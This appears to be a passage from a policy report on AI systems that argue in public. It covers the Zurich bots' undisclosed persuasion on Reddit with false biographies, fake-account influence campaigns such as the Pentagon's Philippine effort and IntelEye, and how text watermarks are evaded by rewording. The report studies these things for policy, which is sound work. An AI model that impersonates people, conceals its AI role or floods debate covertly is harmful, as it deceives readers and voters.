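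This weakens one argument that honest bots must lose to dishonest ones. A bot that argues with evidence can admit to being an AI without becoming much less persuasive. But these experiments tested only that disclosure. Naming the operator could reduce a bot's persuasiveness more, as it did in the fact-checking experiment where people's responses split along party lines once they knew a verdict came from Grok. Admitting that fifty accounts belong to one group would reduce it the most, because the accounts would no longer look like a crowd of separate people.

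### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, its users learned that some of the commenters arguing with them were bots. The Decoder reports that researchers from the University of Zurich had run AI accounts there for four months, posting 1,783 comments without telling anyone.

According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers who gave these comments extra weight because of the writer's supposed experience were relying on events that never happened.

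The forum's moderators called this "psychological manipulation". Its rules prohibited both undisclosed AI and automated accounts, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a ...". The company banned the accounts and said it was sending the researchers formal legal demands.

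The university had reviewed the project beforehand. A spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the project was one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion (Ho, 2025). According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the ethics committee warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. The university at first stood by its approval, although the principal investigator received a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

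The researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, because the findings would help people understand and defend against manipulation by AI. The moderators feared that publishing them would encourage others to run similar experiments. The researchers eventually decided not to publish. Even the full results could not have shown how much persuasive power a bot loses by identifying itself, because none of the bots did.

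The case for secrecy is that people may behave differently if they know they are talking to a bot. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking for consent without revealing which accounts are bots, as Proma and colleagues did when they put one AI among human peers. This would have been harder in a public forum, where bystanders come and go. But the false biographies were a separate choice, because an AI can argue against an opinion without claiming to have survived an assault.

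The forum's users had agreed to let strangers try to change their minds. The problem was that some of those strangers were invented, which the users had not agreed to. An AI label would have prevented much of the harm by making the biographies obviously false, even if the arguments remained just as persuasive.

It is also unclear how well Reddit would have protected its users if its volunteer moderators had not complained. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a commentary in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, asks why Reddit waited for the moderators before banning the accounts if it could already detect them.

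### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out when people must be told about AI, has applied since 2 August 2026, with one delay. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me?*, providers of AI systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to what the systems generate. The delay did not cover the duties to inform readers.

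Two of those duties matter for the civic group's bot. The first requires the provider to design the bot so that people interacting with it know it is an AI. A provider is whoever develops an AI system and offers it or puts it to use under their own name, so a civic group that builds its own bot could be one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) expressly cover bots on social networks. They count a single reply as an interaction, even if the AI starts the exchange. They exclude messages that pass only between machines, but this exclusion would not apply to a public thread in which two bots argue, because people are meant to read it.

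The guidelines also say that AI agents must disclose the person on whose behalf they act. This is the clearest official answer to whether an arguing AI must say whom it speaks for, but it rests on the Commission's interpretation of the law. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the law more narrowly.

The second duty protects people who read an exchange without taking part. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. These matters include politics, elections and public administration, so a reply about whether polling stations are open would count. The duty applies to each text and each new reader, so a bot that labels only its first reply in a thread has not properly informed someone who sees only the third.

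**The exception for human review.** The second duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and check the facts, not just the grammar. The public must also be able to find out who is responsible. If an AI substantially changes the text after the review, the exception no longer applies.

The civic group could meet these conditions by preparing its replies before election day, having an expert check them, and publishing the name of its editor. The text would then need no AI label under the second duty. But if software chose where to post the replies and sent them by itself, the first duty would probably still require one. If a staff member reviewed and posted each reply, neither duty would seem to apply.

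The law can reasonably accept a responsible editor in place of a label. A reader who wants to know whether the stations are open benefits more from somebody having checked than from knowing that software wrote the first draft. Still, adding a label is so easy that the group has no good reason to leave it out.

A person who runs a bot purely as a private activity does not have the second duty, but the company that supplies the AI system still has its own duty. The law also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A new version of the Zurich experiment might therefore be legal under Article 50 if it met that test, though research ethics rules and data protection law would still apply.

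Article 50 doesn't require anyone to list their other accounts, and it does little to reveal who is paying. Under the guidelines, a company that hires an advertising agency but doesn't control how the agency uses AI does not have to label the result. An agency like the French one could disclose its use of AI without naming its clients, unless another law, such as one on political advertising, required it to name them.

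National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### California and the platforms

California's bot law is older and much narrower. It took effect in July 2019 and covers accounts that are wholly or almost wholly automated, according to Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots*. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is illegal to use a bot to communicate with someone in California only if all of the following are true:

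1. The user intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity.
2. The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message.
3. The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

The account that invents a ballot shortage to keep people from voting would probably break this law, though a prosecutor would have to find the operator and prove what they knew. The civic group's bot would be safe because of its label, and probably even without one, since it isn't trying to deceive anyone about whether the stations are open. Schwartz (2019), writing for California trial lawyers soon after the law passed, also thought bots serving the public would be largely unaffected.

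LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) reports that a bill to widen California's law, AB 410, passed the State Assembly 77 to 2 in June 2025 but stalled in a Senate committee that August. Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that another California law will require large businesses to disclose their AI chatbots starting in 2027. That requirement probably won't apply to a small civic group, since it is unlikely to count as a large business.

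The laws require different things of the same bot:

| Rule | Must it say it is an AI? | Must it say whom it speaks for? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to people who interact with an AI | Yes | Yes for AI agents, on the Commission's reading |
| EU duty to people who read AI text on public affairs | Yes, unless a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility | Only if it relies on that exception |
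| California's bot law | Only if it would otherwise be deceiving people to make a sale or influence a vote | No |

None of the three makes the bot say who pays for it or which other accounts its operator runs.

Platforms and forums can be stricter than the law. In r/changemyview, even a labelled bot would have broken the rule against automated accounts. In 2023, Twitter accepted the Polish bot that answered hateful posts, and the bot's profile labelled it as automated. A civic group therefore has to check the rules of each place where it wants to post, including those written by volunteer moderators.

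A note in the profile may be enough for a platform, but it probably isn't enough for the EU. Disclosures that people can easily miss don't count under the Commission's guidelines, and someone scrolling through replies rarely opens each account's profile. The label should be in the reply itself or next to the account's name.

### What if only honest operators obey?

Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, points out that much of the disinformation aimed at Europe comes from Russia and China, which fines will not deter. The law formally covers operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines, but in practice they are almost impossible to reach. Operators with a lot to hide are therefore less likely than others to label their bots.

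This objection would be strong if labels put honest bots at a serious disadvantage, but the experiments suggest that they don't. Some operators are also businesses with offices, bank accounts and clients, which makes them easier to regulate than a foreign intelligence service. If a French agency published thousands of unlabeled AI-written political articles today, European regulators could act against it unless it could show that a qualified person had checked each one.

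Disclosure rules also let platforms act without deciding who is right. A platform could remove the accounts that posed as Americans worried about data centres because their operators lied about who they were, and still leave everyone else free to make the same argument.

A more serious risk is that readers will treat a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the post. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, almost a third of people who saw no label suspected an AI. If honest bots all carry labels, that suspicion could fade, which would help covert bots. Platforms should therefore avoid presenting unlabelled posts as human.

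### Why watermarks do little for short replies

Labels are easy to remove. Someone can copy a bot's text into a new post without its label, and a screenshot can cut the label off. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the text itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one published by Google DeepMind:

1. At each step, a language model has several plausible next words, such as "overcast" and "grey".
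2. Normally, a random number decides between them. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words decide instead.
3. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices fit the pattern.

A detector needs many such choices to identify watermarked text with confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the choices match the key half the time in ordinary text and 70% of the time in watermarked text.

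| Length of text | Matches expected in ordinary text | Matches expected in watermarked text | Chance that ordinary text scores that high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply with 20 free choices | 10 | 14 | About 6% |
| Longer text with 200 free choices | 100 | 140 | Less than one in ten million |

A platform that flagged every short reply with at least 14 matches would wrongly flag about 58 of every 1,000 written by people. Factual replies are even harder to identify because the model has fewer words to choose from, as there are only so many accurate ways to say that a polling station closes at eight. An AI that argues back will often write short, factual replies, which are the hardest to identify.

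A platform could get around this by checking an account's posts together. In the example, ten short replies contain 200 free choices, which is more than enough to detect a watermark. But the platform would need access to each AI company's detector, and it would find nothing if the operator used a model without a watermark.

A determined person can remove a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that light editing probably leaves some of its watermark in place, but replacing every word removes it. It also says that some older Anthropic models may not reliably include the watermark when the user changes certain settings.

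Even a perfect watermark would show only that an AI wrote the text. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies the user or their organisation, which protects privacy but means it can't show who runs an account. Watermarks may help a platform catch careless operators, but they can't replace a visible label that names the group responsible.

### When people are accused of being bots

Once readers expect bots, "you're a bot" becomes an easy way to dismiss a person. The accused can do little to disprove it. A watermark detector can't clear them, because text without a watermark may still be machine-written. In the Central African Republic, rival covert networks correctly accused each other of being fake. A real resident accused by either network would have had trouble disproving it.

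No one knows how often such accusations silence people, but readers are poor judges of who wrote something. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, an AI wrote every message, yet more people thought the unlabelled version came from a person than from an AI. Readers can presumably also mistake a person's writing for an AI's.

Detectors can mistake people who use AI to help them write for bots. Anthropic's watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and translations by Claude carry the watermark too. Someone who writes a post in Polish and has Claude translate it into English could therefore be taken for a bot, although every opinion in the post is their own.

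These are good reasons to put the duty to disclose on the people who run bots, rather than make everyone else prove they are human. A platform that suspects an account should look at its behavior, such as whether it posts all night or in step with hundreds of others. A watermark alone should never be enough for a ban, and people should be able to appeal to a human reviewer without revealing their names in public.

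The civic group's bot should follow the same principle when it replies. It can show that the stations are open without calling the other account a bot, an accusation that is hard to prove and might be wrong.

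## Who may run an AI that argues in public?

Civic groups and individuals have the best claim to run an AI that argues in public, as long as they disclose that it is theirs. Governments have money and information that others lack, but they can use such a system against their critics. In 2020, a US government attempt to answer Chinese falsehoods became a covert campaign against vaccines. Political parties and platforms also have good reasons to answer false claims, but each has an interest in which claims get answered.

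### Labelled government agents

A government often has the facts first. An election office, for example, knows which polling stations are open and has a duty to tell people. A state can also pay for a system that keeps working between elections, and voters can remove politicians who misuse it.

A state could run or approve the labelled defensive agents that Schroeder and colleagues propose. They call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", because a government could use the agents to suppress dissent or to promote whoever holds office. They would accept it only under strict conditions:

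1. Somebody independent oversees the agents.
2. The public can audit the criteria for calling something a manipulative campaign.
3. Every message carries a watermark and an open label that names its source.
4. The agents act only where someone has detected and verified manipulation.

The criteria would do the most to protect critics. To detect swarms, Schroeder and colleagues look at whether accounts are authentic and independent rather than whether their claims are true. A government that followed this approach could not use its agents against a newspaper for printing a hostile article. However, real protest movements also post in sudden bursts, and the researchers admit that these are hard to tell apart from swarms. Once an agent has permission to reply, somebody must also decide what it says, so the government still ends up judging what is true.

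The last condition is hard to reconcile with Schroeder and colleagues' proposal that the agents also warn communities before a campaign takes hold, when there may be nothing to verify. Limiting early warnings to procedure, such as how and where to vote, would remove most of the difficulty, because an election office can publish polling hours even when it has no opponent to answer.

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, charities and international bodies that would publish verified incident reports. If state agents could reply only after the observatory had confirmed a campaign, the government would no longer choose its own targets. But confirmation would take time, and a false video like the one about Talarico can spread widely within a day.

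### A proposal to answer Iran

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a more ambitious plan while the United States and Israel were in conflict with Iran in 2026. For CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, Macias and Vacca collected 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 suspicious accounts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Posts that played on divisions over the war did best, averaging 150 reposts each.

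Macias and Vacca want the White House to seek bipartisan support for a truthful messaging campaign that would use confirmed combat footage to counter AI fakes. They also want platforms to label state-sponsored posts and to work with the government on AI agents that would counter-message and find accounts for human review and removal.

There is a good case for part of this. If a hostile state secretly addresses Americans about a war, their elected government should be able to answer openly. The military also has real footage, which is an obvious response to fake footage.

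But the study did not establish that Iran ran any of the accounts, as Macias and Vacca acknowledge. They picked accounts that resembled earlier Iranian ones, for example by posting like bots or linking to Iranian websites. About 42% of the posts were reposts of other people's material. Common themes included fuel prices and whose interests the war served. Ordinary opponents of the war also raise these issues, and 61% of Americans disapproved of the war. An AI that answered such posts for the White House would often be arguing with citizens about whether their country should be at war.

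This plan does not meet all the conditions for defensive agents, and an earlier Pentagon campaign in the Philippines also fell short of them.

| Condition | CSIS's plan for Iranian narratives | The Pentagon's campaign in the Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight | Seeks support from both parties but names no overseer | The military overrode diplomats who objected |
| Public criteria for manipulation | Describes how the researchers chose accounts, but proposes no official test | The whole operation was secret |
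| Clear marking | The White House would speak openly; the plan has no rule for labelling AI agents' messages | Accounts posed as Filipinos |
| Use only against verified manipulation | Researchers did not confirm who ran the accounts | China had spread falsehoods, but the campaign attacked its vaccines |

### What happened when people ran the accounts

The Philippine campaign began as a response to disinformation. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), Chinese officials claimed without evidence in March 2020 that an American service member might have brought Covid-19 to China. That spring, the US military started its own campaign from a base in Tampa, Florida. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation.

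The accounts told Filipinos not to trust Chinese masks, test kits or the Sinovac vaccine, the main vaccine available there for about a year. Elsewhere, the military exploited Muslims' fears that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac said it used no pig products. A senior officer told Reuters the aim was to see "how we could drag China through the mud".

Several checks failed. At least six senior State Department officials objected, but a secret order from 2019 let commanders bypass them. Facebook warned the military in summer 2020, and the military promised to stop its Covid propaganda but didn't. In spring 2021, the National Security Council ordered the military to stop, yet some deceptive posts continued into the summer. A Pentagon review later found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors.

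Nobody knows how much harm the campaign did. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, but Reuters could not find out how many people saw the posts or refused a vaccine because of them. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated. This low rate is weak evidence that the campaign did harm, because an earlier controversy over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary of vaccines.

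Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) has better data on the reach of a related set of accounts. It examined pro-Western campaigns that Twitter and Meta had removed, including some of the accounts in the Pentagon's review. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. One fake news outlet promised to debunk myths about Central Asia, but its posts got almost no response. Two videos from the Central Asian campaign did go viral, one of them about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

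The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data declared a connection to the US military, which suggests that a government can find an audience without hiding its role. It doesn't prove that openness attracts followers, since those accounts may have differed in other ways. Money may matter more than openness. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a Pentagon campaign that drew tens of millions of views, apparently through paid advertising.

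Reuters' *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports that the Pentagon told the Philippine government it had "vastly improved oversight" since 2022. Commanders must now work closely with diplomats, and the rules restrict messages aimed at whole populations. But these are internal rules, and the 2019 order shows how easily a defence secretary can change them in secret. AI could also remove another safeguard, the staff who might object or talk to a reporter. Reuters uncovered the campaign partly by talking to people who had worked on it, and a fleet of agents would need fewer such people.

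Officials have remained interested in this kind of work. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a document in which US Special Operations Command sought machine learning to influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments". CSIS's *Channeling Augustus* argues for using AI agents in offensive information operations, where they would help decide whom to target and when. Neither plan would limit agents to answering verified manipulation.

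In a March 2026 cable, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to counter foreign propaganda on X and to work with military psychological operations units (Satter, 2026, *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’*). The cable also suggested using Community Notes and unspecified AI tools, Lawfare reports. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) supports the effort because embassies can follow what is circulating locally and already know people there. This gives them a real advantage over contractors in Florida. But the cable also aims to amplify pro-American local voices, and the US military has often secretly paid such people. Paying them is honest only if audiences know about it.

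In *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*, Klonick (2026) objects to the government endorsing one company's platform by name. Independence matters because a company that had become the government's partner might hesitate to take down accounts that serve American interests. Twitter and Meta took down such accounts in 2022.

### Parties and their contractors

When someone uses a fake video to accuse a candidate of misconduct, the candidate's staff may be the only people who can disprove it quickly. Voters also expect parties to argue for their own side and can discount what they say. A bot that posts under a party's name is openly partisan, so it may mislead people less than a supposedly independent fact-checker with hidden party funding.

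The main objection is that parties spread disinformation themselves. Schroeder and colleagues count domestic politicians and parties among its major sources, and doubt that they will restrict tools that help their own campaigns. A party also has a strong incentive to treat damaging but accurate reports as attacks. The researchers therefore want safeguards to cover parties, candidates and officeholders, and their contractors and friendly media.

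Contractors matter because they can do what a party would not do under its own name. The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that ran about 1,000 AI-controlled fake accounts before Israel's elections. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye called this defensive research into how people could misuse AI models, and a co-founder said the agents had not been very successful. But real users saw comments from accounts that posed as people. A party's contractor could offer the same excuse, so the rules should depend on what the accounts do in public, whatever purpose the operator claims.

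### Platforms

A platform can see data about its accounts that nobody else can. X used network addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to the US military in Tampa, while readers saw only names and photographs. A platform's AI could tell readers that the same operator runs a group of accounts without taking a position on what the accounts claim.

Platforms can already remove posts, show them to fewer people or add information. Wihbey (2024), in *Chatmods, Counterspeech & Disinformation Disruption*, suggests that they also run chatbots that talk to users about problematic behaviour. Many campaigns spread claims that are true or partly true, and for those a conversation may work better than removal. It also leaves the original speech in place.

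In a survey in the United States, Britain and Canada, about half of respondents accepted chatbots starting conversations with users about abuse. More than 85% worried that the bots would misunderstand context or words, and 56% to 62%, depending on the country, thought they might create division. Support for chatbots that intervene against abuse may not extend to chatbots that argue about politics.

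A platform that argues is also no longer just a host for other people's speech. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Wihbey points out that a platform's own chatbot would clearly be publishing, and asks whether it would need a further exemption. Platforms also have a conflict of interest, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. X runs AI notewriters that draft Community Notes, which gives it some influence over what gets corrected, although users' ratings decide which notes appear. Platforms are therefore better suited to revealing who is behind a campaign than to rebutting its politics.

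### Civic groups

Civic groups don't hold office or sell advertising next to the posts they answer, and some have years of practice. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, want the law to recognise them as partners in regulating platforms. Local groups may also understand disputes that large companies' software misses. Chala (2026) found that in Ethiopia, the most widely used general classifier could not process Amharic or Afan Oromo and, even after translation into English, detected only about a tenth of hate speech. Unpaid volunteers bore the political and psychological burden of that failure.

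However, anyone can claim good intentions, as the makers of the Malaysian election platform did. Real civic groups also have causes and donors, and nobody elected them. A group devoted to one side of a conflict might run a bot as unreliable as the pro-Israeli FactFinderAI.

Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, propose public rules on who may use AI for counterspeech, when and how. At a minimum, they want operators to disclose AI authorship and treat social groups equally. A civic group could make equal treatment easier to check by publishing every claim its bot assessed, including those it did not answer. Outsiders could then see whether the bot corrected one party's falsehoods and ignored the other's.

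### Should citizens do the arguing themselves?

Benesch and Buerger (2024) argue in *Can AI Rescue Democracy?* that people should not outsource online debate to AI at all. They imagine someone who organises a protest, sees that it is raining and sends robots to march instead. The robots could carry the same signs, but the protest would lose its point. Benesch and Buerger think the same applies to online debate, because responding is itself a civic act.

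Benesch and Buerger, who study counterspeech at the Dangerous Speech Project, describe several benefits of people answering hatred themselves. Silent readers often feel safer joining in, and the targets feel less alone. Those who speak up say that practising online makes them braver elsewhere. Benesch and Buerger also doubt that AI can be funny or nimble enough. That was more plausible in early 2024, but their argument about civic action doesn't depend on it.

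The protest comparison works well for solidarity, because a crowd of marchers shows that many people care about something and a crowd of robots doesn't. It works badly for factual questions, because a voter who wants to know whether a polling station is open needs a correct answer, whoever or whatever writes it. People may have a democratic duty to debate those whose ideas they abhor, but there seems to be little reason to extend that duty to bot fleets, which have no ideas of their own.

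There are also too few people willing to answer all the hate speech online. Obermaier and colleagues cite a study in which only 25% of Germans who saw hate speech online had intervened. Others stay silent because they expect personal attacks or doubt that a reply will help. Those who do respond can't keep up with the volume, and AI makes it easy to flood them with abuse in return.

Benesch and Buerger accept that counterspeech is tiring and time-consuming, and they want AI to support the people who do it. The moderators of #iamhere, a network of more than 150,000 people in 16 countries, spend many hours a week looking for hateful comments. In interviews, experienced counterspeakers mostly wanted help finding posts, because they rarely struggled to write replies. People who had not yet tried counterspeech were more interested in an AI coach.

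Such coaching seems to work, at least by readers' ratings. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), replies that ordinary people wrote with AI's help seemed more effective but less authentic in tone. They largely kept the writers' own thoughts, especially when people used AI mainly to rewrite a finished draft. People were also more willing to post replies they thought would be effective, so the help might bring in some who would otherwise stay silent.

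A fully automated reply may encourage people too. Rieger and Haim describe experiments with 809 people in which AI-written counterspeech could make them more willing to join in. The effect was stronger when people did not know that an AI had written it, which gives operators a reason to hide the AI's role. Obermaier and colleagues suggest that AI handle logic and contradictions while people offer empathy and solidarity. That would suit the ballots rumour, where a bot could post the official notice and residents could say they had just voted.

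### Does a right to speak cover an agent?

Politicians already read out speechwriters' words, and people who aren't fluent in English can post through translation programs. Schroeder and colleagues think that personal AI could help people who lack time or language skills take part in politics, if its use is clearly disclosed and it impersonates nobody. A ban on all AI-written argument would take that help away and deprive readers of true replies they want.

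The comparison with a speechwriter weakens as the person does less. A politician reads the speech and chooses to give it. Someone who tells an agent to defend a party all day may never see its posts, some of which may express views the person rejects. Those posts are harder to call the person's own speech, though the person should still be responsible for them.

A right to speak also doesn't include a right to pose as a thousand people. If a platform stops someone from running a thousand invented personas, that person can still express the same opinion from one account. Rieger and Haim argue that no democratic legal system can legitimately ban opinions as such. Lawmakers have a stronger case for restricting false identities and hidden coordination, whichever side uses them.

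Governments can't rely on freedom of speech, which protects people from the state, so an agency needs legal authority to run a bot. In the United States that authority is unclear. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* (2024) describes the rules on what agencies may do in this area as sometimes contradictory. The military is not allowed to target Americans with propaganda, but Americans can read a post on X that is meant for people abroad.

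### When speech costs almost nothing

The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic argument for answering falsehood with more speech. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), he wrote that "the fitting remedy for evil counsels is good ones". He also said that the remedy depends on there being enough time for discussion, which a voter who reads a false rumour on the way to the polling station may not have.

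The argument also depends on people being able to see the answer. Suppose a thread about the missing ballots has 100 replies, two of them from residents who have just voted. Someone who reads 20 replies at random has a 36% chance of seeing at least one of the residents' replies. If bots on both sides add 900 more, the chance falls to 4%, even though nobody has removed either reply. Obermaier and colleagues warn that AI counterspeech could contribute to this problem, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has called "censorship by noise".

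Honest operators could also flood public debate. If 10,000 supporters of a candidate each ran one labelled agent that posted 20 replies a day, they would publish 200,000 replies a day, about four times Doppelgänger's output. Each supporter would have a reasonable claim to free speech, and a limit of one agent per person would not reduce the number of replies.

More speech can still help when it adds a fact that readers lack and appears where they will see it. The first reply with the election office's notice does that, but the next 500 copies add nothing new. A platform could therefore group replies that make the same point and show one of them, with a count of the people and AI agents that posted it. Every reply would remain available, and the two residents would be much easier to find.

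## Should model developers permit or refuse these uses?

Model developers should let people run openly labelled AIs that argue in public, and refuse anyone who wants fake identities or hidden coordination, whichever side they are on. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban deceptive campaigns. OpenAI also bars honest political campaigns from automating their messages, while Anthropic treats campaign content as legitimate. Refusing all these uses would do little to stop a determined influence operation, because open-weight models can write persuasive text almost as well as the best closed ones. It would mostly hinder small groups that can't run such a model themselves.

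### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's usage policies set rules for customers, and its Model Spec describes how the model should respond. A customer can therefore break the usage policies by how they use a text that the Model Spec allows the model to write.

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. They prohibit customers from using the company's services for deceit, spam, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting).

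OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an undated help article, defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, directly or by implication. Campaign staff may use OpenAI's models for internal memos and for speeches that a person will deliver. No one, inside or outside an official campaign, may use them to run a public campaign chatbot, automate campaign posts and comments, or connect campaign messages to distribution tools. The ban also covers messages tailored to particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews them.

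Neither OpenAI document mentions rebuttal, so whether a bot may argue back depends on the claim it answers. A reply saying that polling stations are open supports no candidate and doesn't seem to be campaigning. But if James Talarico's campaign had used a bot to deny the false accusation against him across X, it would have been advocating for a candidate at scale, even if every word was true. A newspaper's bot reporting that nobody had produced evidence for the accusation would be harder to classify.

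In the 27 October edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instead allowed its models to help with general persuasion but not to help manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. A model could write a speech for a candidate, but it was supposed to refuse to write posts that stirred up anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 by playing on their economic worries. The rule applied whatever the cause, so it would also have covered a counter-campaign that played on those worries. OpenAI did not object to all counter-messaging. In one example, the model refuses to write a recruitment pamphlet for the terrorist group ISIS and offers to explain how families and teachers can counter such propaganda.

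OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, introducing the current edition on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous edition in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers the two similar in practice. The company's "red lines" are unchanged and include a commitment not to let anyone use its models for manipulation at scale or to erode participation in civic life.

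Anthropic began with a similar ban and then relaxed it. In May 2024 it prohibited all campaigning and lobbying with its model Claude, according to *U.S. elections readiness* (Anthropic, 2024). A revised policy took effect on 15 September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Neowin reports that this policy replaced the blanket limits on political content with narrower ones on deceptive or disruptive uses.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) summarises the company's election rules. Customers may not run deceptive political campaigns, create fake digital content to influence political discourse or spread misleading information about voting. Anthropic treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request. The update doesn't mention rebuttal, but a truthful reply under the speaker's own name would not seem to break any of these rules.

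OpenAI's original reason for its ban has weakened. The Daily Beast quotes an early statement in which the company said it was still studying how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and would not allow campaigning applications until it knew more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have since found that personalisation added very little. OpenAI now says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is reasonable, but the company has not said what would show that they had adapted.

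OpenAI requires governments to get approval before using its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. It can also exempt particular partners, including governments, from some of its other rules after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. The policy doesn't specify whether an exemption could cover posts under false identities, like those the Pentagon used against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines.

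### Why defence and attack look alike

Suppose someone asks a model for a short, convincing rebuttal to a post claiming that polling stations have run out of ballots. The same request would produce a reply that corrects a falsehood if the stations have plenty, or one that hides a failure voters need to know about if they have run out.

A model that can search the web may find the election office's notice, but it may still lack information about which account will post the reply, how many others will post it, and who will read it. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in the 2025 Model Spec, noting that when a customer connects to a model through their own software, the model can't determine whether there is a separate user or what that user sees.

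Operators can also lie about their purpose. The makers of the Malaysian election platform presented it as protection against disinformation, and IntelEye called its thousand fake accounts defensive research. OpenAI anticipated a similar deception in one of its examples. A 41-year-old father tells the model which candidate he is leaning towards and asks it to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments, not ones tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This protects the public but gives honest users less useful help.

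Some operators describe live activity as a test. Mowshowitz says that under the new Model Spec, OpenAI's models should by default treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation. This is a sensible precaution for an agent that can post in public, because people will read its replies even if its operator calls the activity a test.

A company can learn much more from an account's requests together than from each one alone. In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, OpenAI saw people write prompts in Chinese asking for comments that sounded like they came from Americans. They also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms, and uploaded a work report about keeping backup accounts and avoiding detection. In "Tech and Tariffs", one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with comments.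 OpenAI could recognise these operations as deceptive without deciding whether data centres raise electricity bills.

OpenAI could not establish which institution the "Tech and Tariffs" operators worked for. It also found a related group of accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company's records would not have revealed them, and its investigators had to look at how the accounts behaved on X.

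Automated detection would also flag many innocent people. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 accounts asking for political replies belong to influence operations. A detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 accounts, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts, or about 15%, belong to an operation, so banning them all would mostly remove ordinary users. The detector would still help human investigators choose which accounts to examine.

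### Four possible rules

A developer could **refuse all automated public persuasion**, so that its software could not be used to post arguments of any kind to the public. OpenAI's campaigning ban comes close to this for elections. The developer doesn't need to judge who is honest or right, so the rule is simple and fair between political sides. It also prevents well-meaning groups from filling the feed with their own bots, as they would in the contest model when posts are easy to produce.

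However, the rule blocks true replies as well as false ones. The company must also decide whether correcting a fact counts as persuasion. If it does, an election office can't automate replies to rumours about voting. If it doesn't, operators will describe their arguments as corrections, and the company will have to check facts after all.

A developer could instead **permit these uses with disclosure**, letting anyone run an arguing AI that identifies itself and its operator. Readers would then know whose argument they were judging, and the labelling experiments suggest that honest operators would lose little by disclosing their use of AI.

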